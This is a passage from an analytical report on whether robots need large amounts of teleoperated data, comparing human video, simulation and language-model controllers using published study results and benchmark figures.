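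These results weaken the case for premise 2 less than they first appear to. The average task score rose by about 11 points for each tenfold increase in video. If that trend continued, reaching an average of 90 percent would take more than 2 billion hours of video, well over Goldberg's 100,000 years. Four data points are too few for a reliable forecast, and the calculation holds robot demonstrations at 10 hours per task, which a company could easily increase. But it shows that human video can help at every scale, while making a robot dependable can still take a very large amount of it.

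Nobody outside Dyna has repeated the experiment. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* notes that the company released neither the model nor the data, and that it designed and scored the tests itself. Of the 39 tasks used to measure prediction error, 27 come from a public dataset, so others could repeat part of the test. Smaller projects give the result some support. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) kept its robot data fixed and increased human video from zero to 7,831 hours, and success on four real tasks rose with each increase. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, JD.com reports continued gains up to 53,000 hours.

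### Human and robot hours compared directly

More human video helps, and in one test it helped at least as much as the same amount of robot data. *HumanScale* pretrained the same world-action model on either 5,000 hours of human video or 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then trained both versions on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. On new recordings of those tasks, the prediction error was nearly the same, at 0.0067 after human video and 0.0071 after robot data. On 25 tasks that neither version had been trained on, it was 0.0204 after human video and 0.0254 after robot data.

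Pretraining on more hours of robot recordings barely reduced the error on the unpractised tasks, and 100 hours of human video led to a lower error than 5,000 hours of robot recordings. The team attributes this to the speed and variety of the human videos. People move faster than teleoperated robots and pause less, so 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 separate movements, compared with 8,000 in the same amount of robot data. The human videos also came from a far wider range of places.

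There are three reasons for caution. The team kept the robot pretraining tasks separate from the test tasks, but doesn't say it did the same for the human video, which may well show people doing similar things. The paper's abstract also makes it sound as if human video beat robot data on a physical robot, because it reports success rates 52.5 and 90 percentage points higher alongside a comparison of equal amounts of pretraining data. Those gains are actually over a model with no robot or human pretraining, and the team didn't test the robot-pretrained version on a physical robot. Finally, the team has an interest in human video doing well, since it works with HumanNet, a video collection that two of its members created.

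*Open-HumanWAM*, a follow-up by much of the same group, measured completed tasks instead of prediction error. The team gave each model 50 demonstrations of each of 50 simulated two-armed tabletop tasks in plain surroundings, then tested the models in the same surroundings and in altered ones.

| Human video used in pretraining | Success in the same surroundings | Success with new backgrounds | Success with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height |
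|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 29% | 8% |
| 100 hours | 87 to 89% | 49% | 22% |
| 5,000 hours | 87 to 89% | 62% | 32% |
| 50,000 hours | 87 to 89% | 73% | 43% |

Adding human video to the robot demonstrations improved results only when the surroundings changed. In a test on a physical robot, the video also helped in familiar conditions, but it helped more when conditions changed. With 50 demonstrations per task and no human video, the robot succeeded in 57.5 percent of trials in familiar conditions and 2.5 percent after the team changed the tablecloth or the lighting. With 50,000 hours of video, it succeeded in 87.5 and 67.5 percent, respectively.

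Even the robots trained on the most video did worse when their surroundings changed. The team's finished model, with an improved training recipe, succeeded in 92 percent of simulated trials in familiar surroundings and 69 percent in fully altered ones. Some of the resistance to change can also come from varying the colours and brightness of the images in the robot demonstrations, which is easier than collecting more video. A model with 1,000 hours of human video succeeded in 29 percent of the fully altered scenes, compared with 52 to 54 percent in a similar setup that added this variation. That gain is slightly larger than the one from increasing the video from 100 to 50,000 hours.

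Adapting to a new tablecloth is also much easier than doing a new task. On RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, the finished model succeeded in only 1.5 percent of trials on tasks for which it had no demonstrations. Xiaomi's model, pretrained largely on handheld-gripper recordings, succeeded in 3.6 percent. Neither kind of data has yet produced a robot that can reliably do a new task from instructions alone.

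The follow-up repeated the comparison between human and robot pretraining at equal hours. At 100 hours, robot data had a small advantage in altered surroundings. From 500 hours upwards, human video did better in every setting, and 1,000 hours of it beat 5,000 hours of robot recordings. The likely reason is again variety. A separate test compared datasets that gained tasks and places as they grew with datasets that covered all 2,288 tasks from the start. Both series ended with the same 5,000 hours, but the one that began with fewer tasks improved more steeply, so it must have started further behind.

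### What an hour of human video is worth

Estimates of how much video of people it takes to replace a given amount of robot data differ enormously, so the two are not interchangeable. *Open-HumanWAM* gives one estimate for pretraining followed by demonstrations and another for a robot that attempts tasks with no demonstrations, guided by a picture of the desired result. Four smaller projects compare human and robot demonstrations of the same task. *Hand2Robot* (2026) and *HumanEgo* (2026) tested tasks such as inserting toast and serving bread, while *EgoLoAF* (2026) and *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026) tested humanoids that also had to move around.

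| Source | Human data | Robot data | Approximate exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-HumanWAM*, with demonstrations | 1,000 hours: 48% success with new backgrounds | 5,000 hours: 46% | 1 human hour is worth more than 5 robot hours |
| *HumanEgo* | 30 minutes of collection: 95% | 30 minutes of collection: 65% | 1 human demonstration is worth several robot ones |
| *EgoLoAF* | Score of 73.1 | Score of 74.4 from the same number of frames | About equal |
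| *Hand2Robot* | 100 demonstrations plus 20 robot ones: 80% | 60 demonstrations: 82% | 2.5 human demonstrations replace 1 robot one |
| *EgoHumanoid-V2* | 200 demonstrations: 53% on both tasks | 50 demonstrations: 63% and 57% | More than 4 human demonstrations replace 1 robot one |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, without demonstrations | 45,938 extra hours: 2.5 points gained | 12,613 extra hours: 8.7 points gained | 13 human hours are worth 1 robot hour |

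The last rate somewhat understates the value of human video, because the team added the video after the robot data had brought the easier gains. But even at the lowest cost ratio in the previous section, where an hour of video costs a tenth as much as an hour of teleoperation, 13 hours of video cost more than one hour of teleoperation. The same human video did better on a physical robot attempting 20 tasks without demonstrations, raising success from 20 to 30.5 percent.

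*Hand2Robot* shows why a single exchange rate between human and robot demonstrations can mislead. Twenty robot demonstrations alone gave 48 percent success, and adding 100 human ones raised it to 80 percent. If 2.5 human demonstrations could always replace one robot demonstration, the 100 human ones alone should have matched the 60 percent success of 40 robot ones, but they reached only 8 percent. The policy apparently needed a few robot demonstrations to learn how the robot's body moves before it could make good use of the human ones.

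Some methods don't need robot demonstrations. The *HumanEgo* policy reached 95 percent on serving bread without any. The *EgoLoAF* policy also learned its tasks from human demonstrations alone, although it received information about how hands and objects interact that the teleoperated version didn't. Both results come from a handful of tasks, so they show that robot demonstrations are sometimes unnecessary, but not that a general-purpose robot could do without them.

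The mix of robot and human data matters in large datasets too. *Open-HumanWAM* combined 14,618 robot hours with 45,938 human hours, so robots supplied about a quarter of the training examples. Raising the robot share to half without adding any data increased success on ten harder physical tasks from 19 to 27 percent, but reduced it on ten easier ones from 42 to 31 percent. A larger share of either human video or robot data can therefore hurt performance on some tasks.

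Human demonstrations can be the better choice even when each one is less useful for training, because a person can record more of them in the same time. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports that one hour of a person's work yields 214 human demonstrations or 38 teleoperated ones. The advantage varies by task. In *EgoHumanoid-V2*, a robot demonstration of pulling a curtain took 5.45 times as much labour as a human one, and 200 human demonstrations nearly matched the results of 50 robot ones with 27 percent less labour. For closing a laptop, a robot demonstration took only 2.92 times as much labour, so 200 human demonstrations took 37 percent more labour than 50 robot ones, and they gave a worse result.

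In some projects, human video has already replaced most robot data, measured in hours. DYNA-2 used a million hours of human video and at most 140 hours of robot recordings across all 14 tasks. Premise 4 therefore looks wrong about the bulk of pretraining. It is more accurate about the last stage of training, where nearly every system still needs recordings from its own robot for each new task. If a general-purpose robot had to learn 10,000 tasks at 10 hours each, it would need 100,000 hours of teleoperation, which is affordable but no longer a small amount.

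### Goldberg's doubts a year later

Goldberg objected in 2025 that software follows hands and objects in video too roughly to produce reliable training data. He was right about the measurements. Zheng and colleagues call their own hand tracking noisy, and *Open-HumanWAM* discarded more than half of its 104,000 candidate hours, partly because the estimated movements jumped about or the hands weren't visible. But he seems to have overestimated how precise the labels must be for pretraining. Errors that would ruin a single demonstration may largely cancel out over thousands of hours, and a small set of robot recordings can then correct the remaining errors. About four fifths of the *Open-HumanWAM* footage came from the internet, the source Goldberg doubted.

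His concern about precision may still hold for the hardest tasks. Without demonstrations, none of the four *Open-HumanWAM* versions plugged a cable into a power strip in ten attempts each. The version trained only on robot data also failed, so the failures can't be attributed to human video alone. DYNA-2 succeeded with the lockbox after training with demonstrations, which suggests that human video can contribute to quite precise work.

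The supply of suitable video may be a bigger problem than its precision. Goldberg's 35,000 years of YouTube come to about 307 million hours, but the large projects described here relied on egocentric video, and most people on YouTube are presumably filmed by someone else. Video shot from across the room shows less of the hands and doesn't match the robot's viewpoint. Even all of YouTube would supply less than a sixth of the 2 billion hours that Dyna's trend implies for an average score of 90 percent.

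## Whether simulation can replace robot data

Simulation is the other substitute that premise 4 rules out. Software can generate robot experience without a robot or an operator. The main obstacle is the sim-to-real gap, which is how much worse a policy trained in simulation performs on a physical robot. For some skills this gap is small. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, reports that the humanoid maker Figure collected years' worth of simulated walking in a few hours, and the trained policy then worked on a real robot "with no tweaks or changes". He adds that the method works less well for many other tasks. The most important of these is handling objects, which makes up most of the work in a home or factory.

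### How a policy learns by trial and error

Imitation learning needs recordings of the right movement. In simulation a policy can also learn by reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score the result. The policy tries a movement, a program calculates a reward, and training makes the movements that earned more reward more probable. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = the average of (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T) over many attempts

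where r_t is the reward at step t. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used this method at OpenAI. Their simulated hand earned a small reward for moving the cube closer to a target position, 5 points for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. Nobody showed the hand where to put its fingers. At each step the policy received the positions of the fingertips and the cube, and chose a small change for each of 20 joints. The simulator then computed how everything moved.

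A reward carries much less information than a demonstration. If a robot hand drops a cube, the penalty doesn't indicate which finger was at fault, so training needs a huge number of attempts to identify the mistake. On a physical robot, this would take too long and wear out the hand. A simulator can run thousands of copies at once, faster than real time, and dropping the cube does no damage.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) shows how cheap simulated experience can be. The researchers trained walking policies for about 1,000 robot bodies, with 4,096 simulated copies of each body practising in parallel. The training took five days on 160 GPUs and covered more than 2 trillion simulation steps. If each step represents a fiftieth of a second, that is about 1,270 years of walking, and each simulated year took about 15 GPU-hours. Even at $5 per GPU-hour, a simulated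 year would cost about $75. A year of teleoperated recordings would cost $630,000 to $1.25 million at the selling prices in the section on costs.

A year of simulated walking is less useful than a year of teleoperation, and simulating camera images would take more computing power. But with a difference this large, developers can waste most of the simulated experience and still benefit. They are then limited mainly by computing power and the labour of building virtual scenes and writing rewards.

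### How randomization helps a policy transfer

A policy trained in a single simulated world learns to rely on that world's particular details, just as one trained on demonstrations from a single kitchen does. Domain randomization varies these details between attempts. If ξ stands for the settings of one simulated world, such as its friction, masses and lighting, training maximises the policy's average performance J(π, ξ) over many random values of ξ. The policy can then work in the real world if the real world resembles some of the simulated worlds it was trained in.

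Akkaya and colleagues measured the effect of randomization on the model that located the cube from camera images. Without randomization, the model's average error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images, which made the model useless in reality. With randomization, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

A policy won't transfer to a real robot if the simulated worlds vary too little, but it learns very slowly if they vary widely from the start. OpenAI's method began with a single world and widened each range of variation as the policy improved. OpenAI tested the method on an easier task, in which the hand turned a block to as many as 50 target positions in a row. A policy trained with ranges that engineers had set by hand averaged 42.5 targets in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. One trained for the same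 time with widening ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. The two scored about the same in simulation, so a high simulated score is weak evidence that a policy will transfer.

Randomization works especially well when the policy has a memory. In simulated tests, the hand's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about four seconds each. Erasing the policy's memory partway through slowed it down again. The policy had apparently been using its memory to estimate the properties of its particular cube.

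### Walking and soccer

The embodiment study produced a single policy that can control bodies it has never trained on. The researchers generated 1,012 bodies, including humanoids and robots with four or six legs, by varying limb length, number of knees and joint range. They trained a specialist policy for each body by trial and error, then trained the single policy to imitate 817 of these specialists. The single policy receives a description of the body it controls.

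It then controlled two commercial robots from the Chinese company Unitree without further training. Neither robot was in the training set, though similar bodies were. The four-legged Go2 crossed grass, cobblestones and gravel, although training had covered only flat ground, and it kept walking with a steady limp when the researchers restricted one knee. The H1 humanoid walked less well, but it could move forwards, backwards and sideways on rubber mats in a laboratory. Simulation therefore replaced all of the robot recordings for basic walking.

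The variety of robot bodies mattered more than the volume of data here too. With only 5 percent of the training bodies, collecting more simulated recordings from each soon stopped improving performance. Adding new four- and six-legged bodies stopped helping at around 100, while adding humanoids kept helping up to the full set, probably because humanoids fall over more easily.

Soccer demands more of a robot than walking does. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes how S1, the company's general robot model, learned the game by playing against recent versions of itself in simulation. Its only objective in this stage was to score. As S1 improved, so did its opponents, which kept the practice difficult. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that it practiced for more than 140 simulated years, or about 1.2 million hours. According to Skild, S1 learned to shield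 the ball, tackle and get up after a fall, and it can play against people and other robots in the real world.

Before S1 began self-play, Skild pretrained it on human videos, recordings from sensor gloves, simulation and teleoperation. The model then practised dribbling and kicking in drills, each with its own reward and a human movement to follow. Skild has not published the computing power, the training time or the method of transfer, and Humanoids Daily cautions that the announcement doesn't show any improvement on commercial tasks. Soccer also suits self-play unusually well, because a goal is easy to detect and an opponent constantly creates new situations. Doing laundry involves no opponent, and a program can't easily detect whether a shirt is neatly folded.

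Nikita Rudin, who runs the robotics company Flexion, credits simulation with rapid progress in locomotion but considers even locomotion far from solved. In TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026*, he explains that camera images add noise and make transfer from simulation to real robots much harder. A robot can cross a level floor using only its sense of its own joints and balance, but it needs to see a staircase or a toy on the carpet.

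### The Rubik's cube hand

The best-known attempt to learn manipulation from simulation alone is OpenAI's robot hand, which was trained to solve a Rubik's Cube. Ordinary software calculated which faces to turn, so the hand only had to make the moves without dropping the cube. Akkaya and colleagues trained the policy for several months on 64 GPUs and 920 other machines while they continued to improve the simulator and the training method. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

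In ten attempts with the real hand at a scramble of 26 quarter turns, the best policy got at least halfway six times and finished twice. These attempts used a cube with sensors that reported the angle of each face. When the policy had to judge the angles from cameras, it got halfway twice and never finished. A full scramble took 43 successful moves, including the flips that brought the right face to the top. If all moves were equally difficult, finishing 20 percent of the time would mean succeeding at about 96 percent of them, so the hand was unreliable at the whole task despite being quite skilled at each move.

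This result counts against a strict version of premise 4, because the policy handled a complicated object without learning from any real recordings. But it also shows that trial and error can require a lot of experience. Thirteen thousand years is 114 times the human video used to train DYNA-2, and eight skills that each took that long would exceed Goldberg's 100,000 years. A general-purpose robot trained this way could use more hours of experience than it would take to read a language model's training text, although nobody would have to record those hours. The figure is from 2019 and includes months of changes to the system, so repeating the project today might take much less experience.

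### Why contact is hard to simulate

Until a finger touches a cup, the force between them is zero. A moment later it may be several newtons, and it changes abruptly if the cup begins to slip. Small errors in a simulator can therefore produce a completely different outcome. Two fingers pinching an object from opposite sides can hold it up only if

2 × μ × N ≥ m × g

where μ is the friction coefficient, N is the force from each finger, m is the object's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 300-gram cup weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the simulator sets μ to 0.5, each finger must press with 2.9 newtons, and a policy might learn to use 3.2. If the real cup has a μ of 0.4, it needs 3.7 newtons and slides out of the grip.

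A walking robot also depends on friction, but it can usually correct a slight slip with its next step. Its maker knows the robot's weight and motors, and the ground mostly stays still. In manipulation, the simulator must also model the object, which may be soft or have moving parts inside. OpenAI's team calibrated its simulated hand against the real one, but did not try to measure the cube's dynamics and relied on randomization instead.

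In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how far current simulators depart from reality. They filmed objects falling, sliding, colliding and bending with 16 motion-capture cameras, repeated each experiment 20 times, and recreated 14 types of experiment in the simulators Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton. They entered each object's measured physical properties and left all other settings at their defaults. The scores below compare each simulator's error with the normal variation between real trials. A score of 1 means the simulated motion was as far from the real average as a typical real trial.

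| Experiment | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.0 |
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.6 | 22.5 | 22.7 |
| Stretching satin | 0.73 | 1.51 | 0.73 |
| Flinging satin | 128 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Shearing soft foam | 26.1 | 15.3 | 26.6 |

None of the three simulators was accurate throughout. Sliding and gentle stretching came out well in at least two of them, while impacts, fast-moving cloth and squashed foam came out badly in all three. In a real Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging steel balls, the last ball carried away 93 percent of the first one's momentum. Isaac Sim reproduced only about a fifth of that transfer and Newton about a quarter, while Genesis produced no valid result. One likely reason is that the simulations advanced in steps of 1/180 of a second, much longer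 than two steel balls stay in contact, so the software had to approximate the whole collision in one step.

A policy trained in these simulators may still work despite these scores, because developers can tune the settings for their task and a policy that watches the object can correct for some errors. Skild trained its soccer players in Isaac Sim, which put the bouncing ball 15.6 times further from the real average than a typical real trial, and reports that they can play with a real ball. Cloth and foam are more worrying, because a policy that learns to fold a shirt depends on how the fabric bends. Even the best score for bending satin (not in the table) was about 8.

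Learned video models could in principle remove the need for hand-written physics, but they currently simulate simple mechanics less accurately. Wang and colleagues used six of them to continue a scene in which a ball falls. In the most accurate video, the ball accelerated at 1.84 metres per second squared, less than a fifth of the true 9.81. Many of the clips looked plausible, so a developer couldn't have found these errors by watching alone.

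### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

A simulator that is wrong about some things can still teach a robot others. Developers can therefore train on simulated and real demonstrations together, which they call co-training. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, tested this on a robot arm and a humanoid. Goldberg is one of the authors. Their training minimises

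L = α × L_sim + (1 − α) × L_real

where L_sim and L_real are the errors in predicting simulated and real actions, and α is the share of training examples that come from simulation. *HyperSim* (2026) uses the same formula and sets α to 1 for a policy trained without real data, or slightly below 1 to include a little.

Maddukuri and colleagues recorded 20 or 50 real demonstrations for each of six tasks. They also built a simulated version of each task with the same kinds of objects and furniture, but did not copy the real scene exactly. People demonstrated the tasks in the simulator, and software cut these demonstrations into segments, adjusted them to new object positions and rejoined them. This turned 100 human demonstrations into 10,000 for each robot-arm task, and 10 into 1,000 for each humanoid task. The researchers also added an existing collection of simulated kitchen tasks.

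Average success on the real robots rose from 45.3 percent with real data alone to 83.2 percent with the full mixture. Success at closing a cabinet door rose from 10 to 100 percent, which accounted for about 40 percent of the gain, but every task improved. Simulation was particularly helpful when the real demonstrations lacked variety. The humanoid's success with cups and other objects that weren't in its real demonstrations rose from 10 to 80 percent.

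The comparison slightly favors simulation, because the mixed policies also used more human work. For each of the arm's tasks, people gave twice as many demonstrations in the simulator as on the robot. But the extra work probably doesn't explain the whole gain. In a separate experiment with up to 400 real demonstrations, the mixed policy still did better than the one trained on real data alone.

A small share of real recordings also made a large difference. On the humanoid's cup task, with 1,000 simulated demonstrations and 20 real ones, success peaked at 95 percent when 99 percent of the training examples were simulated and 1 percent were real. Training on real data alone gave 65 percent. Raising the simulated share to 99.5 percent and then 99.9 percent reduced success to as low as 60 percent, so the benefit of adding simulation was lost.

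The 99-to-1 ratio describes only how often training draws on each source, so this experiment, like those behind Paxton's estimate, doesn't show how many real demonstrations simulation can replace. Most of the tasks involved picking up a solid object and putting it somewhere else, and the pouring task used a ping-pong ball instead of a liquid. Maddukuri and colleagues say that liquids and deformable objects remain hard to simulate accurately, which limits what their method can do.

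### Vedder's forecast and Goldberg's doubts

Some researchers expect simulation to become much more important once robots have learned the basics from people. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, predicts that robots will go through the same three stages as language models. Developers first trained language models to imitate huge amounts of scraped text, which worked because nearly every additional page contained something new. Then they selected better text and paid people to write expert examples. Since about 2024 they have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts math or coding problems and a program scores its answers. Vedder says most training compute now goes into this last stage.

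He thinks the last stage was necessary because imitation has built-in flaws. A model that doesn't know an answer lowers its prediction error by guessing confidently, because a guess resembles the right answer more than "I don't know" does. It also only observes, so nothing forces it to learn cause and effect. Scoring the final result penalises both faults. He places robot policies somewhere between the first two stages now, with similar reliability problems. People can't keep correcting a robot by hand for every new task, so he expects the solution to be "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real". Developers would rebuild real scenes in a conventional simulator, train the policy there and return it to the physical robot.

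Companies are already trying versions of this. Skild pretrained S1 largely on human data before letting it practise soccer in simulation. World Labs, which makes software that generates 3D scenes, acquired the simulation company SceniX in July 2026. The company's *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes SceniX's system as turning one physical task into many simulated ones for training and testing. Skild and World Labs both have a commercial interest in the approach.

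Training in simulation matches real use less closely for robots than for language models. When a language model practises mathematics, adding a token to a text has exactly the same result as when people use the model. A robot's simulated grip only approximates a real one, so practice can teach the robot to exploit mistakes in the simulator. Developers can correct the simulator with measurements of real objects, but someone has to take those measurements. Each task also needs a reward. One reward design was enough for about 1,000 walking bodies, but folding, wiping and chopping each need a different definition of success.

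Vedder could also be right about reinforcement learning and wrong about simulation. The system from the first section that mastered difficult tasks in one to two hours practised on a real robot, so it did not depend on a simulator getting the physics right. Real practice is slower than simulation and needs a robot for every attempt, but a policy that starts out fairly competent may not need many attempts.

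Goldberg accepts that simulation works for walking and acrobatics, but thinks it falls short for manipulation because contact is hard to model. His work on co-training is consistent with this, since those policies still needed real demonstrations. His doubts apply best to cloth, food, cables, liquids and tight-fitting parts, where success depends on forces and deformations that simulators get wrong. For these tasks, premise 4 still looks largely right about simulation. Vedder's forecast fits walking, balance and recovery from falls, where most training already happens in simulation, and it could extend to rigid objects with some room for error, such as cups and boxes. The Rubik's cube falls between the two groups because it is rigid enough to simulate roughly, but has so many sliding parts that the robot hand still failed most of the time after 13,000 years of simulated practice.

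## Whether language models and conventional engineering reduce the need

Video and simulation give a robot more physical experience to learn from, but developers can also try to reduce how much it needs. They can start a robot policy with knowledge from web images and text, use a general-purpose language model to control the robot, or write some skills as ordinary software. Premise 4 is in doubt if any of these methods replaces much of a robot's own data.

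### What robots inherit from the web

To make a vision-language-action model, developers take a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, and train it on robot recordings until it can output movements. Google researchers did this in 2023 with RT-2, as Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. They trained an existing model on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could turn a camera image and an instruction into numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. In one example, the robot moved a banana to the number 3. The robot recordings only had to teach RT-2 how to move and grip, because the existing model could already recognize a banana and a 3.

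Physical Intelligence measured part of this benefit in its 2025 paper on π0.5, a model trained on both robot recordings and web data. A version trained without the web data did about as well on chores in mock homes, but worse when an instruction named a kind of object missing from the robot recordings. Leaving out recordings from other robots or other homes lowered performance on the chores much more than leaving out web data did. All the versions started from a vision-language model already trained on web data, so the comparison measures only the benefit of continuing to use web data during robot training.

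Lin and colleagues tested more directly how much starting from a pretrained model helps, though only for images. Their pouring policy scored almost nothing without a pretrained image model. Robot models that start this way still have much to learn. In Xiaomi's scaling test, 20,000 hours of pretraining on actions nearly tripled the model's success rate.

A better vision-language model may not close that gap. In an essay on how robotics draws on other AI research, Amelia Michael points out that π0 used a model with only 3 billion parameters, and Figure's Helix used one with 7 billion. Michael argues that once such a model can reliably identify the objects on a table, further progress in language or vision doesn't necessarily improve the robot's movements. The π0.5 results fit this view, since web data helped the robot find the right object more than it helped with the chores.

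Unitree built the reasoning part of its 2026 humanoid model on Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model, and trained it further on over 5 million examples of physical reasoning. According to 智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the finished model handles 64 tasks, including folding towels and making beds, after about 2,500 hours of training on real robots, an average of only 39 hours per task. To know how many hours starting from Qwen saved, we would need to compare it with a version trained without Qwen.

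Generalist, the company behind GEN-0, has mostly given up this kind of inheritance. It trained about 99 percent of the parameters of its next model, GEN-1, from scratch on over half a million hours of physical interaction. The company calls vision-language training a "crutch" for developers who lack robot data, and says there is growing evidence that training from scratch always wins with enough data and compute. Testing that claim would require comparing GEN-1 with a second model trained on the same data but with an inherited start. Even if half a million hours is enough to do without web knowledge, it is only about 57 years, less than a thousandth of Goldberg's 100,000 years.

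### Language models as controllers

Language models have planned robots' work since 2022, when Google's SayCan system broke down requests such as cleaning up a spill into steps like fetching a rag, which separate software then carried out. Companies still divide the work this way. Epoch AI reports that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this kind of planning, and that Musk wants Grok to play a similar role in Optimus. Using a language model to plan saves relatively little robot data, because the robot still has to learn how to perform each step.

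GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can also choose a robot's movements. In a pilot study, *VICTR* (2026) gave Astra an instruction, images from cameras on a robot's head and wrists, and the measured positions of its arms. Astra first wrote a program that sent target positions to the robot 30 times a second and enforced safety stops. The researchers then froze the program, and Astra attempted the tasks by using it to change each gripper's position and orientation.

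*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested Astra on 42 RoboDojo tasks without any pretrained robot policy. Astra succeeded in 22 percent of trials and ranked above all 40 public policies in the comparison. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, did much worse through the same interface. This result challenges premise 4 more directly than anything π0.5 inherited, because no model built for robots chose the movements. But a 22 percent success rate is far from useful, and the researchers had to stop their trials on a real robot because Astra's actions were unsafe.

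Precise work was especially difficult for Astra. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes a test in which it put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra did better. When the robotics company XDOF tested both versions on 16 tasks with physical two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times, average success rose from 19.6 to 41.2 percent, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The new version could also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

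Dedicated robot policies are still better at carrying out movements. In the RoboColiseum simulation, four general-purpose models beat dedicated policies at following instructions and judging spatial relations, but all four trailed a policy called Paimon on tasks such as opening doors and pouring. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a robot that failed to lift a pot because the model recognised the pot but chose an awkward grip. A hint to hold the handles fixed this. A person can therefore supply some of the knowledge these models lack with a sentence, without recording demonstrations, but a sentence cannot teach them how hard to push a puzzle piece that has caught on the edge of its slot.

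An obvious compromise is to combine the two kinds of model. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robot maker Galbot let Astra correct π0.5's targets and prepare its grips. The combination succeeded in 48 percent of trials on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. Over 50 attempts, it reduced token use from 1.13 billion, when Astra controlled the robot alone, to 625 million, which is still 12.5 million per attempt.

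Those tokens make language models slow and expensive controllers. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot models, reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark that uses real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens, mostly because of the failed attempts. Developers could record the successes, without needing a human operator, and train a smaller, faster policy on them. At current prices, though, one recording of a hard task would cost about as much as an hour of teleoperated data in China.

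### What the humanoid test measured

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model practised in five scenes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

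GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, and walking to a goal, which every other model also did every time. These tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six, which include the two chores people most often want a household robot to do, loading the dishwasher and doing laundry. The models got a total of five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, and no laundry attempt ended with an item in the washing machine.

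The implications of these results for robot data depend on how much of the control the language models did themselves. The models worked as coding agents, writing and running programs to direct the robot. If they also had a ready-made controller for balance and walking, somebody else had already solved that part of the problem.

An earlier test of the same humanoid suggests that they did. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gave language models several ways of controlling a simulated G1. None of the models could make it stand up from the floor, and the researchers concluded that current models couldn't control a humanoid without a pretrained policy. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce at most 0.4. Programs written by the models can run much faster, but they couldn't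 make the G1 stand up either. That was in July 2026, and newer models may write better controllers. But it would be surprising if every model Artificial Analysis tested had written one that never failed.

If the models did have a walking controller, the test shows that a language model can direct a body that already balances. This would still count against premise 4, because developers can train walking in simulation without recordings from real robots. The result for the hands is more important, because Astra mastered fitting the part onto the cart with only five practice scenes, which is very little experience with a task. A real part might jam in ways the simulated one doesn't, so the same program could do worse on a physical robot.

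Berman and colleagues also found that a language model is most useful on tasks that a robot policy's training doesn't cover. The best language model completed 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks when it controlled a simulated arm directly. The language models did far better when a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct proposed each movement, but they still did worse than MolmoAct alone because they often overrode good proposals. The researchers then added three tasks that MolmoAct never completed on its own, and the strongest language models completed some of them by correcting its movements. A developer would otherwise need more demonstrations for new tasks like these.

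### Could language models bypass the robot data trend?

Michael made a broader version of this argument before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Robotics companies mostly scale up their own models on their own data, so a new language model usually changes little for them. But Michael argues that general-purpose models might suddenly matter a great deal once they are capable enough. They could control robots, probably by calling on smaller policies for moment-to-moment movement. They could also help researchers build realistic simulations, recover the missing actions from existing video or invent better training methods. These approaches might not require much new robot data, so forecasts based on current scaling trends could be far too pessimistic.

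In the scaling law from the first section, a better starting model might halve the constant A, and with it the part of the error that more data can remove, without changing the exponent α. If α were 0.3, the robot would then reach the same error with a tenth of the data, and the 4 million hours projected from Xiaomi's test would become 400,000. A curve fitted to robots trained without the better starting model would not show this reduction, however well it fitted.

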